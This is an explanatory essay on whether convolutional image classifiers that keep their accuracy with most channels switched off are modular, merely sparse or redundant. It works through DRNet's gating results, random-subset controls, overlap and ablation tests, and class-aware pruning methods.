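# Does running a network on a fraction of its channels show that it is modular or only sparse?

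## What modular, sparse and redundant networks would each predict

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into categories, or classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. It consists of layers of small pattern detectors called channels. Training on labelled images sets the numbers, called weights, inside each channel. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. These networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and researchers still use them to study how a trained network divides up its work.

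One way to study that division is to switch channels off. A network can often tell a few of its classes apart with most of its channels off, as *DRNet* (2019) found with networks that had learned ten or a hundred classes. The network might be modular, with separate parts for separate classes. It might instead be sparse, with a small core that serves every class while the other channels do nothing useful, or redundant, with many channels that duplicate one another. Choosing between two classes might also be easy. Only a modular network would have a separate part for a class such as cats that someone could find, inspect or delete.

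### Channels, masks and sub-tasks

From here on, a channel means a filter, which is a small block of weights, together with the map it produces as it slides over an image. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a colour image 32 pixels square and a filter 5 pixels square that covers all three colours. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 pixel values underneath and adds up the products, plus a constant. The results form a 28-by-28 map of where the image matches the filter. Six filters produce six maps, and every filter in the next layer takes all six as input.

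A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each channel. The network multiplies each channel's map by its entry in the list, so a one leaves the map unchanged and a zero stops the channel from adding anything to the next layer. The weights stay frozen at their trained values, because further training could build an ability that the original network never had. Each weight links a channel in one layer to a channel in the next, so running a third of the channels in every layer uses only about a ninth of the weights.

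Masks usually come from a second, smaller round of training that adjusts nothing except the mask. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), a study of networks that many computers train jointly on different data, gives each channel an adjustable gate value g and minimises

classification error + λ · Σ σ(g)

where σ squeezes each gate value into the range from 0 to 1, and λ is the price of keeping a channel open. After 300 steps, the channels with gate values above zero run and the rest do not. A search like this returns one set of channels that works. It does not establish that no other set would.

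In a sub-task, the network has to distinguish only a few of the classes it learned, such as airplanes and trucks out of ten classes. The network's final output is a score z for each class, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. A masked softmax sums over only the sub-task's classes and gives every other class a probability of zero. Suppose a photograph of a truck scores 5 for car, 4 for truck and 1 for airplane. The full softmax wrongly gives car the highest probability. With only airplane and truck allowed, the masked softmax gives truck a probability of 95% from the same scores, without any change to the network's channels.

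Chance accuracy also rises, from 10% with ten classes to 50% with two. An accuracy of 70% is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect on ten classes, but only two fifths of the way on two. Real networks score higher with fewer classes even when every channel is running. In *DRNet*, VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, scores 93.98% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) and 99.00% on telling airplanes from trucks.

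### Three networks of twelve channels

A function is sparse if it needs only a small share of the channels, whichever classes those channels serve. It is redundant if several different sets of channels would each do the job about equally well. A functional module is a part that does one job, so removing it breaks that job and leaves others nearly intact. The word "functional" distinguishes such a part from a cluster in the network's wiring, which need not correspond to any job, as Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* In an ideal modular network, as Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, the overall task needs every job, only one group of neurons does each job, and each group does only one job.

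Three imaginary networks illustrate the differences. Each has 12 channels and four classes (cat, dog, airplane and truck), and can tell any two classes apart with full accuracy using 6 channels.

- **Network A** has 3 separate channels for every class. Telling cats from dogs takes the 3 cat channels and the 3 dog channels.
- **Network B** has one core of 6 channels that serves every class. The other 6 are idle.
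- **Network C** relies on the same three features for every class, and each feature exists in four copies. One copy of each is enough.

Network A meets all the conditions that Hod and colleagues set. The core of network B does every job at once, and in network C many different groups could do the same job.

A sufficiency test runs only the chosen channels and measures the remaining accuracy. All three networks pass it with half their channels off, so the result that prompted this inquiry does not distinguish them. All three are sparse in the ordinary sense, but a network that is *only* sparse looks like B. In real networks, accuracy varies by degree and need not rise steadily as more channels are kept. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), which ran selected parts of image classifiers, accuracy on the target class peaked at an intermediate size and then fell as larger sets included competing features.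 A small set can therefore be more accurate than the whole network, but that result would not show whether the network is like A, B or C.

The random control, which runs a set of the same size picked without regard to class, is more informative. For cats against dogs, only one of the 924 ways to pick 6 channels out of 12 includes everything A needs, and only one includes B's core. In C, a pick fails only if it misses all four copies of some feature. To miss a given feature, it must draw all 6 channels from the other 8, which can happen in 28 ways. The three features therefore give 84 failures, with none counted twice, because missing two features would leave only 4 channels to draw from. The other 840 picks succeed. Out of a hundred random sets, about 91 should work in C and most likely none in A or B.

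*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) divides this idea into two parts. Redundancy means that part of a layer does as well as the whole. Diffusion means that the copies are spread throughout the layer, so many random subsets work. If the copies were concentrated in a few places, accuracy would vary widely between random draws, so one draw is not enough. The random set also has to keep the same number of channels in each layer as the chosen set. Otherwise it might remove most of a narrow layer that the chosen set left intact, and fail for that reason alone. Hod and colleagues compared each of their groups with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

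A group of channels can beat the random control without being specialised. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also changed almost nothing. The answers depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. A channel in B's core could likewise matter for every class without being specific to any of them.

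### Telling a module from a shared core

A and B give the same results on both tests so far, but they differ in how much the channel sets for different classes overlap. The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of channels two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The cat and dog sets have an IoU of 0 in A and 1 in B. Intermediate values need a baseline, because two random halves of a layer have an IoU of about one third. A's cat–dog and cat–airplane sets also have an IoU of one third, even though A is perfectly modular, because they share the 3 cat channels out of 9. It is better to compare single classes, or pairs with no class in common.

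Unequal set sizes also limit the IoU. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add and to multiply, and found that multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every addition weight had also served multiplication, the IoU could not have exceeded 0.26. They therefore also report the number of shared weights divided by the size of the smaller set, which equals 1 whenever one set lies inside the other.

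Network C can look like network A if overlap is the only measure. If the mask search settles on one arbitrary copy of each feature, two classes' masks share no channel 42% of the time, and their average IoU is 0.17. Repeating the search for the *same* class from a new starting point distinguishes C from both A and B, because the search returns the same channels every time in A and B but not in C. Trained models can show similar redundancy. In a second experiment, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons for each of a series of two-step riddles. Among the riddles where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one language model and 7 of 8 for another.

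A removal test switches off the chosen part and measures which abilities fail. Silencing A's 3 cat channels ruins recognition of cats but not of the other classes. Silencing the channels chosen for cats in B ruins recognition of every class. In C, silencing one copy of each feature does no harm because three copies remain. Only silencing all four copies of a feature does damage, and it harms every class. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a redundant part may affect behaviour only after the primary part is gone. A removal that does no harm is therefore weak evidence that the removed channels did nothing.

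The test also has to score classes other than the target. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) put 75 small sub-networks from language models through three checks. Nearly all kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when run alone, every one beat 100 random sub-networks of the same size, and removing any of them cut accuracy on the task to 0.5% or less. That is good evidence that these sub-networks perform the task. But B's core would also pass all three checks, because none of them involves a second task.

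In a double dissociation, removing the cat channels lowers accuracy on cats but not dogs, and removing the dog channels does the reverse. One direction alone would be ambiguous, since cats might just be the harder class and the first to suffer from any damage. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this pattern neuroscience's gold standard for modularity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested for it and also measured how much the neurons for different tasks overlap. They took the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six language models. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks of the same kind (two forms of arithmetic, say) and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. Removing one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on tasks of the same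 kind and by 2.5% on the others. Both results lean towards A, the modular network, but the separation between kinds of task is only partial.

The gold standard, a double dissociation, has known flaws. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that the psychologist David Plaut trained to link written words to meanings. Damage to one set of connections hurt abstract words more and damage to another set hurt concrete words more, although the network had no separate module for either. Concrete words had more semantic features and so relied more on one kind of connection. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that a network with a single mechanism will show some apparent double dissociations by chance, in the tails of a bell curve. Repeating the removal with many random sets guards against chance, but not against the effect in Plaut's network. A clean double dissociation can also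 appear when a network has learned the same function twice. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do the same addition on two separate pairs of numbers. Removing the weights for one pair left accuracy at 2% on that pair and 100% on the other, and the reverse removal gave 2% and 99%.

All of these tests treat the channel, neuron or weight as the unit, but modules could also be made of combinations of units. Saha and colleagues studied recurrent networks in which dividing up individual units gave almost no double dissociation (at best 0.08 on their index). Dividing up *combinations* of units, defined by a linear transformation of the network's activity, raised the index to 0.47. High overlap between channels is therefore evidence against modules made of channels, but is only weak evidence about modules made of combinations of units.

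### Easy sub-tasks and uneven layers

The remaining explanation has more to do with the task than with the network. So far A has needed both its cat and its dog channels to tell the two apart. With only two answers allowed, either set might be enough, because whatever does not look like a cat must be a dog, and vice versa. In that case 167 of the 924 random picks succeed, or 18% instead of 0.1%. If an easy pair needs only two particular channels of the 6 in B's core, 210 picks succeed, or 23%. These results can look like redundancy, even though neither network contains any duplicate channels. Scoring the same random sets on a hard pair and on all the classes helps to distinguish redundancy from an easy task. C's random sets should keep working, while sets that succeeded only because the choice was easy should fail. An easy task can also mislead removal tests, since A can lose its cat channels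 and still get the pair right if cat and dog are the only permitted answers.

The extreme case is a sub-task with a single class. In one badly skewed training run in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, the whole network recognised 0% of cat pictures, while 41 selected channels recognised 100%. The paper interprets this as a surviving ability that the full network fails to use. A new classifier trained on the network's frozen features does much better than the original, which also supports that view. The 100% alone is weak support because it was measured only on cat pictures, and a network that answered "cat" to every picture would score the same.

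Different explanations can also apply to different layers of one network. A few edge detectors near the input might serve every class while later channels specialise. In the adding and multiplying networks, Csordás and colleagues found more sharing in the input and output layers than in between. Redundancy can also be concentrated in one layer. When *Investigating Channel Pruning through Structural Redundancy Reduction* (2019) artificially widened one layer of VGG16, removing random channels from that layer worked much better than removing the channels picked by a leading importance score. An average over the whole network can hide these differences. If half the layers overlap completely and the rest not at all, the average IoU is 0.5, although no single layer has that value. The predictions below are therefore for one layer at a time.

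| Test | Modular (A) | Sparse shared core (B) | Redundant (C) | Easy sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the chosen channels | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Run random channels, same number per layer | Fails | Fails | Usually holds, for all classes | Holds on easy pairs, fails on hard pairs or all classes |
| Overlap between different classes | Low | High | Often low, by accident | No clear prediction |
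| Overlap between repeated searches for one class | High | High | Low | Low if many sets are good enough |
| Remove one class's channels, score all classes | That class fails | Every class fails | Little changes | No clear prediction |
| Double dissociation between two classes | Yes | No | No | No clear prediction |

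## Accuracy when only the channels chosen for a few classes run

*DRNet* is a direct sufficiency test because it leaves the weights frozen and covers three different networks. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers. ResNet18 adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for phones. The method was designed to save power, since a device that only has to tell cats from dogs wastes power running channels that serve other classes. Ten classes already allow 1,024 sub-tasks, too many to search one by one, so the method finds channels for each class separately and combines them when a sub-task comes up.

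### Choosing channels with gates

Every channel gets a gate, a number λ that multiplies the channel's map. All gates start at 1, so the network at first behaves normally. For one image x at a time, *DRNet* then adjusts the gates, and nothing else, to minimise

D( f(x), f(x; λ) ) + γ · Σ |λ|

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities from the full network, and f(x; λ) is the list with the gates in place. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds γ = 0.05 per unit of gate value, which pushes each gate towards zero unless it is needed for that image. The formula doesn't include the image's true label, so the gates are fitted to reproduce the network's own output, including its mistakes.

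The search takes 30 steps and keeps every gate between 0 and 10. It accepts a result only if the network's top answer stays the same, and otherwise sets all the gates back to 1. The share of channels that survive depends partly on when the search stops. With the paper's learning rate (0.1) and momentum (0.9), the penalty alone takes 29 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0, so after 25 steps a channel with no effect on the output would still have a gate of about 0.17.

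A channel's importance for a class is its average gate value over 100 images of that class. For a sub-task, the union rule takes each channel's highest importance among the classes involved and sets the channel's mask entry to one if that value reaches a threshold. The thresholds are low. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 0.006, so a channel qualifies if its gate was 0.6 for just one of the 100 images. The rule therefore keeps almost every channel that the network relied on for any of the images.

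The search does not use the sub-task. The airplane gates keep the channels that distinguish airplanes from all nine other classes, but the airplane-truck sub-task only requires distinguishing airplanes from trucks. A search for that pair alone might find a smaller set of channels.

*DRNet* also describes an XOR rule, which runs a channel only if its importance for one class differs enough from its importance for the other. The idea is that features common to cats and dogs cannot help to tell them apart. The paper reports that this rule does about as well as the union rule on pairs, but gives neither accuracies nor a threshold. This success is weak evidence against a shared core, even though an XOR rule would leave nothing running in network B, the imaginary network with one shared core. The rule compares degrees of importance, so it can keep channels that matter to both classes. A channel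 with importances of 0.30 and 0.20, for example, would survive any threshold near 0.006, and the paper does not report how many shared channels the rule dropped.

### Results on small photographs

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so each accuracy for a pair of classes corresponds to a number of mistakes out of 2,000 images. The table covers an easy pair (car and deer), an average one (airplane and truck) and the hardest (cat and dog).

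| Network | Pair | Accuracy, all channels | Accuracy, chosen channels | Mistakes, before and after | Channels running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Airplane–truck | 99.00% | 98.85% | 20 → 23 | 33% |
| VGG16 | Car–deer | 99.85% | 99.40% | 3 → 12 | 32% |
| VGG16 | Cat–dog | 92.85% | 92.20% | 143 → 156 | 40% |
| ResNet18 | Airplane–truck | 99.40% | 98.10% | 12 → 38 | 53% |
| ResNet18 | Car–deer | 99.90% | 98.10% | 2 → 38 | 52% |
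| ResNet18 | Cat–dog | 93.65% | 92.25% | 127 → 155 | 73% |
| MobileNetV2 | Airplane–truck | 99.00% | 98.70% | 20 → 26 | 13% and 45% of last two layers |
| MobileNetV2 | Car–deer | 99.90% | 99.70% | 2 → 6 | 14% and 47% of last two layers |
| MobileNetV2 | Cat–dog | 92.30% | 91.85% | 154 → 163 | 9% and 35% of last two layers |

With two thirds of its channels off, VGG16 makes only three more mistakes on airplanes and trucks. *DRNet* calls the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for that pair but less fair for ResNet18 on cars and deer, where mistakes rise from 2 to 38. When accuracy is close to 100%, a small drop can multiply the number of mistakes.

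At the standard threshold, a few sub-tasks, including cats versus dogs, lost a lot of accuracy, so *DRNet* lowered the threshold until enough channels ran. For cats and dogs, VGG16 then used 40% of its channels instead of about a third, and ResNet18 used 73% instead of about half. The paper does not mention a separate set of images for this adjustment, so the cat–dog accuracies may be slightly too high. The extra channels suggest that the other pairs use fewer channels partly because they are easy. MobileNetV2, however, runs fewer channels for cats and dogs than for the easy pairs, at least in the two layers that the paper counts. Similar classes may share more channels there, which would make the combined set smaller.

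The reported numbers fit the rule that running a third of the channels uses about a ninth of the weights. A late VGG16 layer has 512 input maps, 512 output maps, and 3-by-3 filters, so it has 512 × 512 × 9, or about 2.36 million, weights. With 33% of both the input and the output channels running, 169 × 169 × 9, or about 257,000, weights remain. That is 10.9% of the original, which is 0.33 squared. *DRNet* reports 11.2% for the whole network, which differs slightly because the layers do not all lose the same share. For airplanes and trucks, more channels run in the early layers and fewer in the late ones.

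The paper takes this pattern as a sign that late layers are more specialised. Another possibility is that the late layers are larger than a ten-class task requires. In that case the same late channels could be idle for every class, as in network B.

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, *DRNet* averaged results over 200 random pairs of classes, so that a lucky choice of pair would matter little. Accuracy fell from 98.15% to 97.12% in VGG16 with 48.6% of its channels running, and from 98.93% to 97.49% in ResNet18 with 63.1%. The error rate rose by more than half in VGG16 and more than doubled in ResNet18. MobileNetV2 fell from 98.84% to 98.31% with 36.0% and 12.7% of the channels running in its last two layers. With 200 random sets of three classes, VGG16 ran 54.9% of its channels and fell from 96.31% to 94.82%. That is only about six percentage points more of its channels than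 it ran for pairs, which implies that classes share many channels.

These results show that the chosen channels are sufficient for their classes, but little else. *DRNet* does not test randomly chosen channels, so a random third of VGG16's channels might do as well. It also does not measure how the airplane–truck channels perform on the other eight classes. If they also separated cats from dogs or frogs from horses, the method would have found a general core. Finally, the paper does not test removing the airplane channels from the full network, so we can't tell whether the network could still recognize airplanes without them.

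### Whether the gates find what the network uses

The gates and their settings come from an earlier method, which Wang, Su and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* to explain single predictions. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image they looked for the critical data routing path, the set of channels whose gates stay above zero. In VGG16 the average path contained 13.5% of the channels. The top answer was right for 70.79% of images both with and without the gates, but only because the search rejects any gates that change the top answer. The share of images with the right class among the five highest scores is a better check, and it fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%.

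Wang and colleagues also ran the removal test that *DRNet* lacks. They switched off the 1% of path channels with the largest gates, about five of VGG16's roughly 4,000 channels, and accuracy fell by 33.84 points. Switching off the whole path left almost no correct answers. The paths evidently include channels that the network needs. But each image lost the channels from its own path, so the test does not show whether the network would still have classified images of other classes correctly after the same removal. Removing the core of network B would reduce accuracy just as much.

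There is some evidence that the paths depend on class. In late layers, images of the same class tended to have similar gates, and the tendency grew stronger from layer to layer. The gates also varied within a class. For the tench, a freshwater fish, side views of the fish formed one group and pictures of anglers holding it formed another. A set of channels for a whole class has to cover several such groups, so it will usually be larger than the path for any one image. The similarity within classes is not strong evidence of modules, because the search fits the gates to the network's output, and images of the same class mostly produce similar outputs.

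Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, raised the more basic objection that a small set of channels can reproduce a network's output without being the set that the network used. The networks in question apply ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. A neuron whose value is zero on an image is "dead" for that image and contributes nothing to the output. But if another neuron normally sends it a negative signal, switching off that other neuron can make its value positive. A search for a small set of channels may then keep the previously dead neuron because it now helps to restore the original output.

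To show this, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad search that removed the neuron that contributed least at each step but could never remove a dead one. They ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of those had been dead in the original network. They also tested the gates of Wang and colleagues and found that the selection depended heavily on the gates' starting values. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the selected neurons were very different from those originally active. When all gates started at 1, as in *DRNet*, only about 8% of the selected neurons had been dead, and the selection roughly matched one based on each neuron's measured contribution to the answer.

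The objection therefore applies only mildly to *DRNet*. It limits what we can infer about the full network from the chosen channels, but the accuracies remain valid because those channels did classify the test images. Averaging over 100 images probably weakens the effect further, since a neuron that is dead for one airplane may be active for another.

When a search finds different channels from different starting values, the usual explanation is redundancy, as in network C. Khakzar and colleagues offer another explanation, that some of the alternative sets form only when other parts of the network are off. Researchers who repeat a search should therefore also report how many of the selected channels were active in the intact network.

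### Why ResNet18 kept more channels

ResNet18 ran more channels than VGG16 on every sub-task that *DRNet* lists for both, and usually lost more accuracy. *DRNet* attributes this to the skip connections, which is plausible because a ResNet block's output includes values carried over from earlier blocks. Closing a gate there discards those values for that channel along with the latest block's.

Results for other networks do not fit this explanation well. In the supplement to their paper, Wang and colleagues put gates on the outputs of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet18. The average path for an image used 12.0% of the gated channels, slightly less than the 13.5% for VGG16 and about half the 22.4% for AlexNet, an older and smaller network without skip connections. If skip connections made channels hard to remove, ResNet-50 should have needed the largest share. However,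 its top-five accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 or 1.5 for the other two. The comparison is also imperfect because the channels inside each ResNet-50 block had no gates and kept running.

Part of the difference may come from the thresholds. On CIFAR-10, *DRNet* used 0.006 for VGG16 and 0.002 for ResNet18, and a lower threshold keeps more channels. The paper gives one point per network for each sub-task instead of a curve of accuracy against channels, so it is unclear how the two networks would compare with the same share of channels running.

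Layer width cannot explain the gap between VGG16 and ResNet18, whose widest layers both have 512 channels. MobileNetV2 allows a more direct test of whether narrow layers keep a larger share because they have fewer channels to spare. *DRNet* reports results for two of its layers, one with 320 channels and one with 1,280. On CIFAR-100, the narrow layer kept 36.0% of its channels and the wide one 12.7%, as this explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, the narrow layer kept only 9–14% and the wide one 35–47%, so width alone cannot explain both results. One of the tables may have its labels swapped, or the two versions of the network may have learned to use these layers differently. *DRNet* does not report MobileNetV2's other layers, many of which are narrower still, so these figures are not comparable with the network-wide shares for VGG16 and ResNet18.

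### The gain on ImageNet

*DRNet* reports that switching off channels in VGG16 improved its accuracy on small sets of ImageNet classes. Across 40 pairs drawn from ten random classes, accuracy rose by an average of 14.29 points, with changes ranging from −2.0 to +27.0. Across 40 sets of three classes, the average gain was 7.43 points. More than 90% of the channels were still running, so this is not evidence that a small part of the network is enough. The paper's explanation is that a network with 1,000 classes has learned many contextual associations, such as a blue background with an airplane or a bird, that can only mislead it when two classes are possible.

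*DRNet* reports a strangely low accuracy for the full VGG16 on these small sub-tasks, only 60% to 80%. The same kind of network scored 98.15% on pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, although it scored only 73.8% when choosing among all 100 classes. VGG16's accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is similar, at 70.79%, so its accuracy on pairs should also be far higher than 80%.

The top-five figure from Wang and colleagues can be used to set a lower bound on this accuracy. With a softmax masked to two classes, an answer is right whenever the correct class scores higher than the other.

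- For 70.79% of images the correct class has the highest score of all, so it beats any rival.
- For another 19.20% it ranks second to fifth, so it loses to at most 4 of the 999 possible rivals.
- For the remaining 10.01%, suppose the worst and let it lose every time.

The average over all possible pairs would still be 89.9%, and the true figure is probably much closer to the 98% seen on CIFAR-100. Ten unusually difficult classes could score lower, but randomly chosen ones are unlikely to score this much lower.

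A likely explanation is that the ImageNet baseline did not use the masked softmax. An image would then count as correct only if the network scored its class above all 999 others, and accuracy would average about 71%, in the middle of the reported range. This is an inference, because *DRNet* describes the masked softmax among its general settings but does not say whether it applied to this baseline.

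The accuracies after the gain may be unmasked too, since adding 14 points to a baseline of about 70% gives roughly 84%, which is still below the floor. If neither score used masking, accuracy rises because switching off channels that support the 998 excluded classes lowers those classes' scores, so fewer images get an answer outside the pair. A masked softmax would exclude those answers even with every channel running. The gain would then be real, but it would not mean that the smaller network is better at telling the two classes apart. Scoring the full network on the same 40 pairs with a masked softmax would show whether this explains the gain.

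### Pruning for users who need few classes

Engineers have developed a family of methods, called class-aware pruning, for the same practical problem. Pruning means permanently removing parts of a network. *CAP’NN* (Hemmat, San Miguel and Davoodi, 2020) cites a finding that 22% of the 100 most popular Android apps use only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hemmat, San Miguel and Davoodi (2022), also in *CAP’NN*, add the example of a social media user whose 600 photographs fell mostly into seven classes.

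Some of these methods fine-tune the network, meaning they continue to train its weights after pruning. Only methods that skip fine-tuning test what the original network already contained.

| Method | Classes kept | What it removes | Trains the weights afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRNet* | 2 or 3 | Channels in all layers | No |
| Critical path distillation | 1 against the rest | 90% of channels in the last six convolutional layers | No |
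| CAP'NN | For example, 10 of 1,000 | Channels and neurons in the last layers | No |
| OCAP | For example, 10 of 1,000 | Channels | Yes |
| CATRO | 5 to 20 of 100, or one kind of traffic sign | Channels in all layers | Yes |
| CRISP | From 1 upwards | Single weights and blocks of weights | Yes |

Yu, Qin and Chen make the boldest claim about modules in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). They ranked the channels of a CIFAR-10 VGG16 by how strongly each one responds to a class and how much it affects that class's score. In the last six convolutional layers they kept only the top 10% (52 of 512 channels), and they left the earlier layers whole. They didn't retrain the network, but they set the constants in its output layer to zero. The remaining network had to recognise one class and reject the other nine. It accepted 98.6% of the images from the class it had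 to recognise. They describe the paths for different classes as almost exclusive.

The network also accepted 11.0% of the images from other classes. With 1,000 test images per class, it made about 986 correct acceptances and 990 false ones, so about half the images it accepted were wrong. Unlike the test in *DRNet*, this one includes images from the other classes, but it only checks whether the network rejects them, so it would not detect whether the cat channels could also sort trucks from frogs. *CaptorX* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by members of the same team, describes a framework that reconfigures a network for the classes in use.

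CAP'NN selects channels by firing rate, which is how often a channel or neuron is active for images of a class. In the basic version, Hemmat and colleagues look for rarely active neurons one class at a time and remove them only if accuracy stays within a set margin on *every* class of the full task. This version can therefore remove only neurons that matter little for every class, like the idle half of network B. A second version weights each class by how often the user encounters it and checks accuracy only on the user's classes, so it can also remove neurons that matter for other users' classes.

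The most aggressive version targets "miseffectual" neurons, which push the network towards a wrong class. Hemmat and colleagues cut the size of VGG16 by up to 50% with ten classes kept, while accuracy rose by up to 2.3 points. In the 2022 version, which also covers AlexNet and ResNet-152, they report average reductions of up to 47% and gains of up to 3.9 points, again without retraining.

These gains resemble *DRNet*'s result on ImageNet and probably have a similar cause. Hemmat and colleagues look for confusing classes among all 1,000, including those the user never encounters, and report a gain of up to 3.2 points in top-five accuracy. With only ten possible answers, the right one would nearly always be in the top five already, leaving little room to improve. Their evaluation therefore seems to allow answers outside the user's ten classes, and removing the miseffectual neurons prevents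 some of the wrong answers that a masked softmax would rule out.

Methods that fine-tune can shrink a network much further. In *CRISP*, Aggarwal, Binici and Mitra (2023) remove single weights and square blocks of weights in patterns that suit the hardware, then train the remaining weights for 50 passes through the data. With ten ImageNet classes, their VGG16 keeps more than 95% accuracy while doing 44% of the original computation. They report about 80% accuracy with 73% of the computation for OCAP, which prunes channels on the user's own device and fine-tunes with a stored sample of the training data. *MyML* (2021) also prunes channels to suit one user's classes, but Aggarwal and colleagues note that it loses accuracy when it removes a large share of them. CRISP's advantage is little evidence about modularity, because its weights changed after the selection and it does not select whole channels.

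Class information also helps when a network must keep all its classes, as in *Enhanced Structured Lasso Pruning with Class-wise Information* (2025). Among newer methods for individual users, *Fine-Pruning* (2026) is closer to *DRNet*, because it offers pruning as an alternative to retraining. Each simulated user had two of 1,000 classes. Conventional retraining needed over 90% of the data to match the pruned networks, and accuracy fell only slightly as the number of classes grew. But the sub-tasks were easy, because each had few classes and the experiment drew them from those that the original network recognised best.

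Two papers in this family come closer to testing for modules, because they choose channels for one sub-task and then use them for another. *SECS* (2018) prunes networks for video streams in which a few classes dominate. A model selected for one group of classes performed about as well on a second group as a model selected for that second group, so the method prunes once for all groups. If the network were modular, the first model should have done worse on the second group. The result is consistent with either a core of channels shared across classes or a redundant network.

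Hu, Che and colleagues (2021), in *CATRO*, reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. CATRO keeps the channels that together best separate the classes of a sub-task, then fine-tunes for up to 200 epochs. On CIFAR-100 it cut the computation of a ResNet-32 by 84%, and accuracy on five classes rose slightly, to 93.6%. To test swapping channels between sub-tasks, they used a ResNet-20 trained on 43 kinds of traffic sign and removed about 90% of its computation. On direction signs, the channels chosen for direction signs scored 99.04% and those chosen for speed limits scored 98.53%. On speed limits, the channels chosen for speed limits scored 99.39% and those chosen for direction signs scored 99.08%.

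Hu and colleagues take the gap as proof that their selection is specific to the task. The gap is not trivial in relative terms, since the network made about 50% more mistakes with the wrong channels. But it still got more than 98% of the signs right, far better than network A would do without its direction-sign channels. Fine-tuning may have rebuilt what was missing. The exchange also changed the number of channels in each layer, so part of the gap could come from the shape of the network. Repeating the exchange with frozen weights and matching channel counts in each layer would remove both doubts.

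## Accuracy when channels are chosen without regard to class

*DRNet* lacks a random control, which would run a random third of VGG16's channels, with frozen weights, on airplanes and trucks. Several experiments come close to this control, but they either randomise one layer at a time or retrain part of the network afterwards. Both changes make it easier for a random set of channels to classify images accurately.

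### Random units with a new classifier

Nanda and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer. They froze everything up to that layer and trained a new linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the kept units, on a different image dataset. In a ResNet, each of these units is the average of one channel's map. In VGG16, the units belong to a later layer where each one takes input from the whole image, so they are not channels.

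Their measure of diffused redundancy is

DR = 1 − f / N

where N is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number at which random subsets reach, on average, a share δ of the full layer's accuracy. They could not test every subset, so they tried a few sizes and drew five random subsets of each. The table gives the share of units that they could drop at random with δ = 0.9, which means keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

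| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers (102 kinds) | Pets (37 breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The high figures for CIFAR-10 partly reflect the width of the layers. ResNet18 needed about 102 of its 512 units and VGG16 about 205 of its 4,096. One or two hundred units were enough in all four networks, so the widest layers had the largest share of unneeded units. Nanda and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers and found that narrower layers had less redundancy. With only eight units, the classifier needed almost 90% of them.

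The pass mark is lenient. If the full layer scores 90%, a subset passes with 81%, even though it makes almost twice as many mistakes. *DRNet*'s masks lower accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR.

The same layer also looks less redundant on harder tasks. ResNet50 could lose 90% of its units on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on the flowers. If the layer consisted of complete copies, as in the imaginary network C, the share that could be removed would be about the same for every task. The CIFAR-10 result must therefore be partly due to the task having only ten fairly distinct classes.

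To explain why random subsets work, Nanda and colleagues compared k random units with the layer's first k principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. Once k passed about 20% of the layer, classifiers trained on either did about equally well, while classifiers trained on the k directions with the *least* variation did much worse. The layer's activity seems to vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and each unit responds to a mixture of them. A few hundred units can therefore carry most of the same information as the whole layer, even if no unit is an exact copy of another. A new classifier can learn to separate the mixed directions, but the network's original output weights might not do so.

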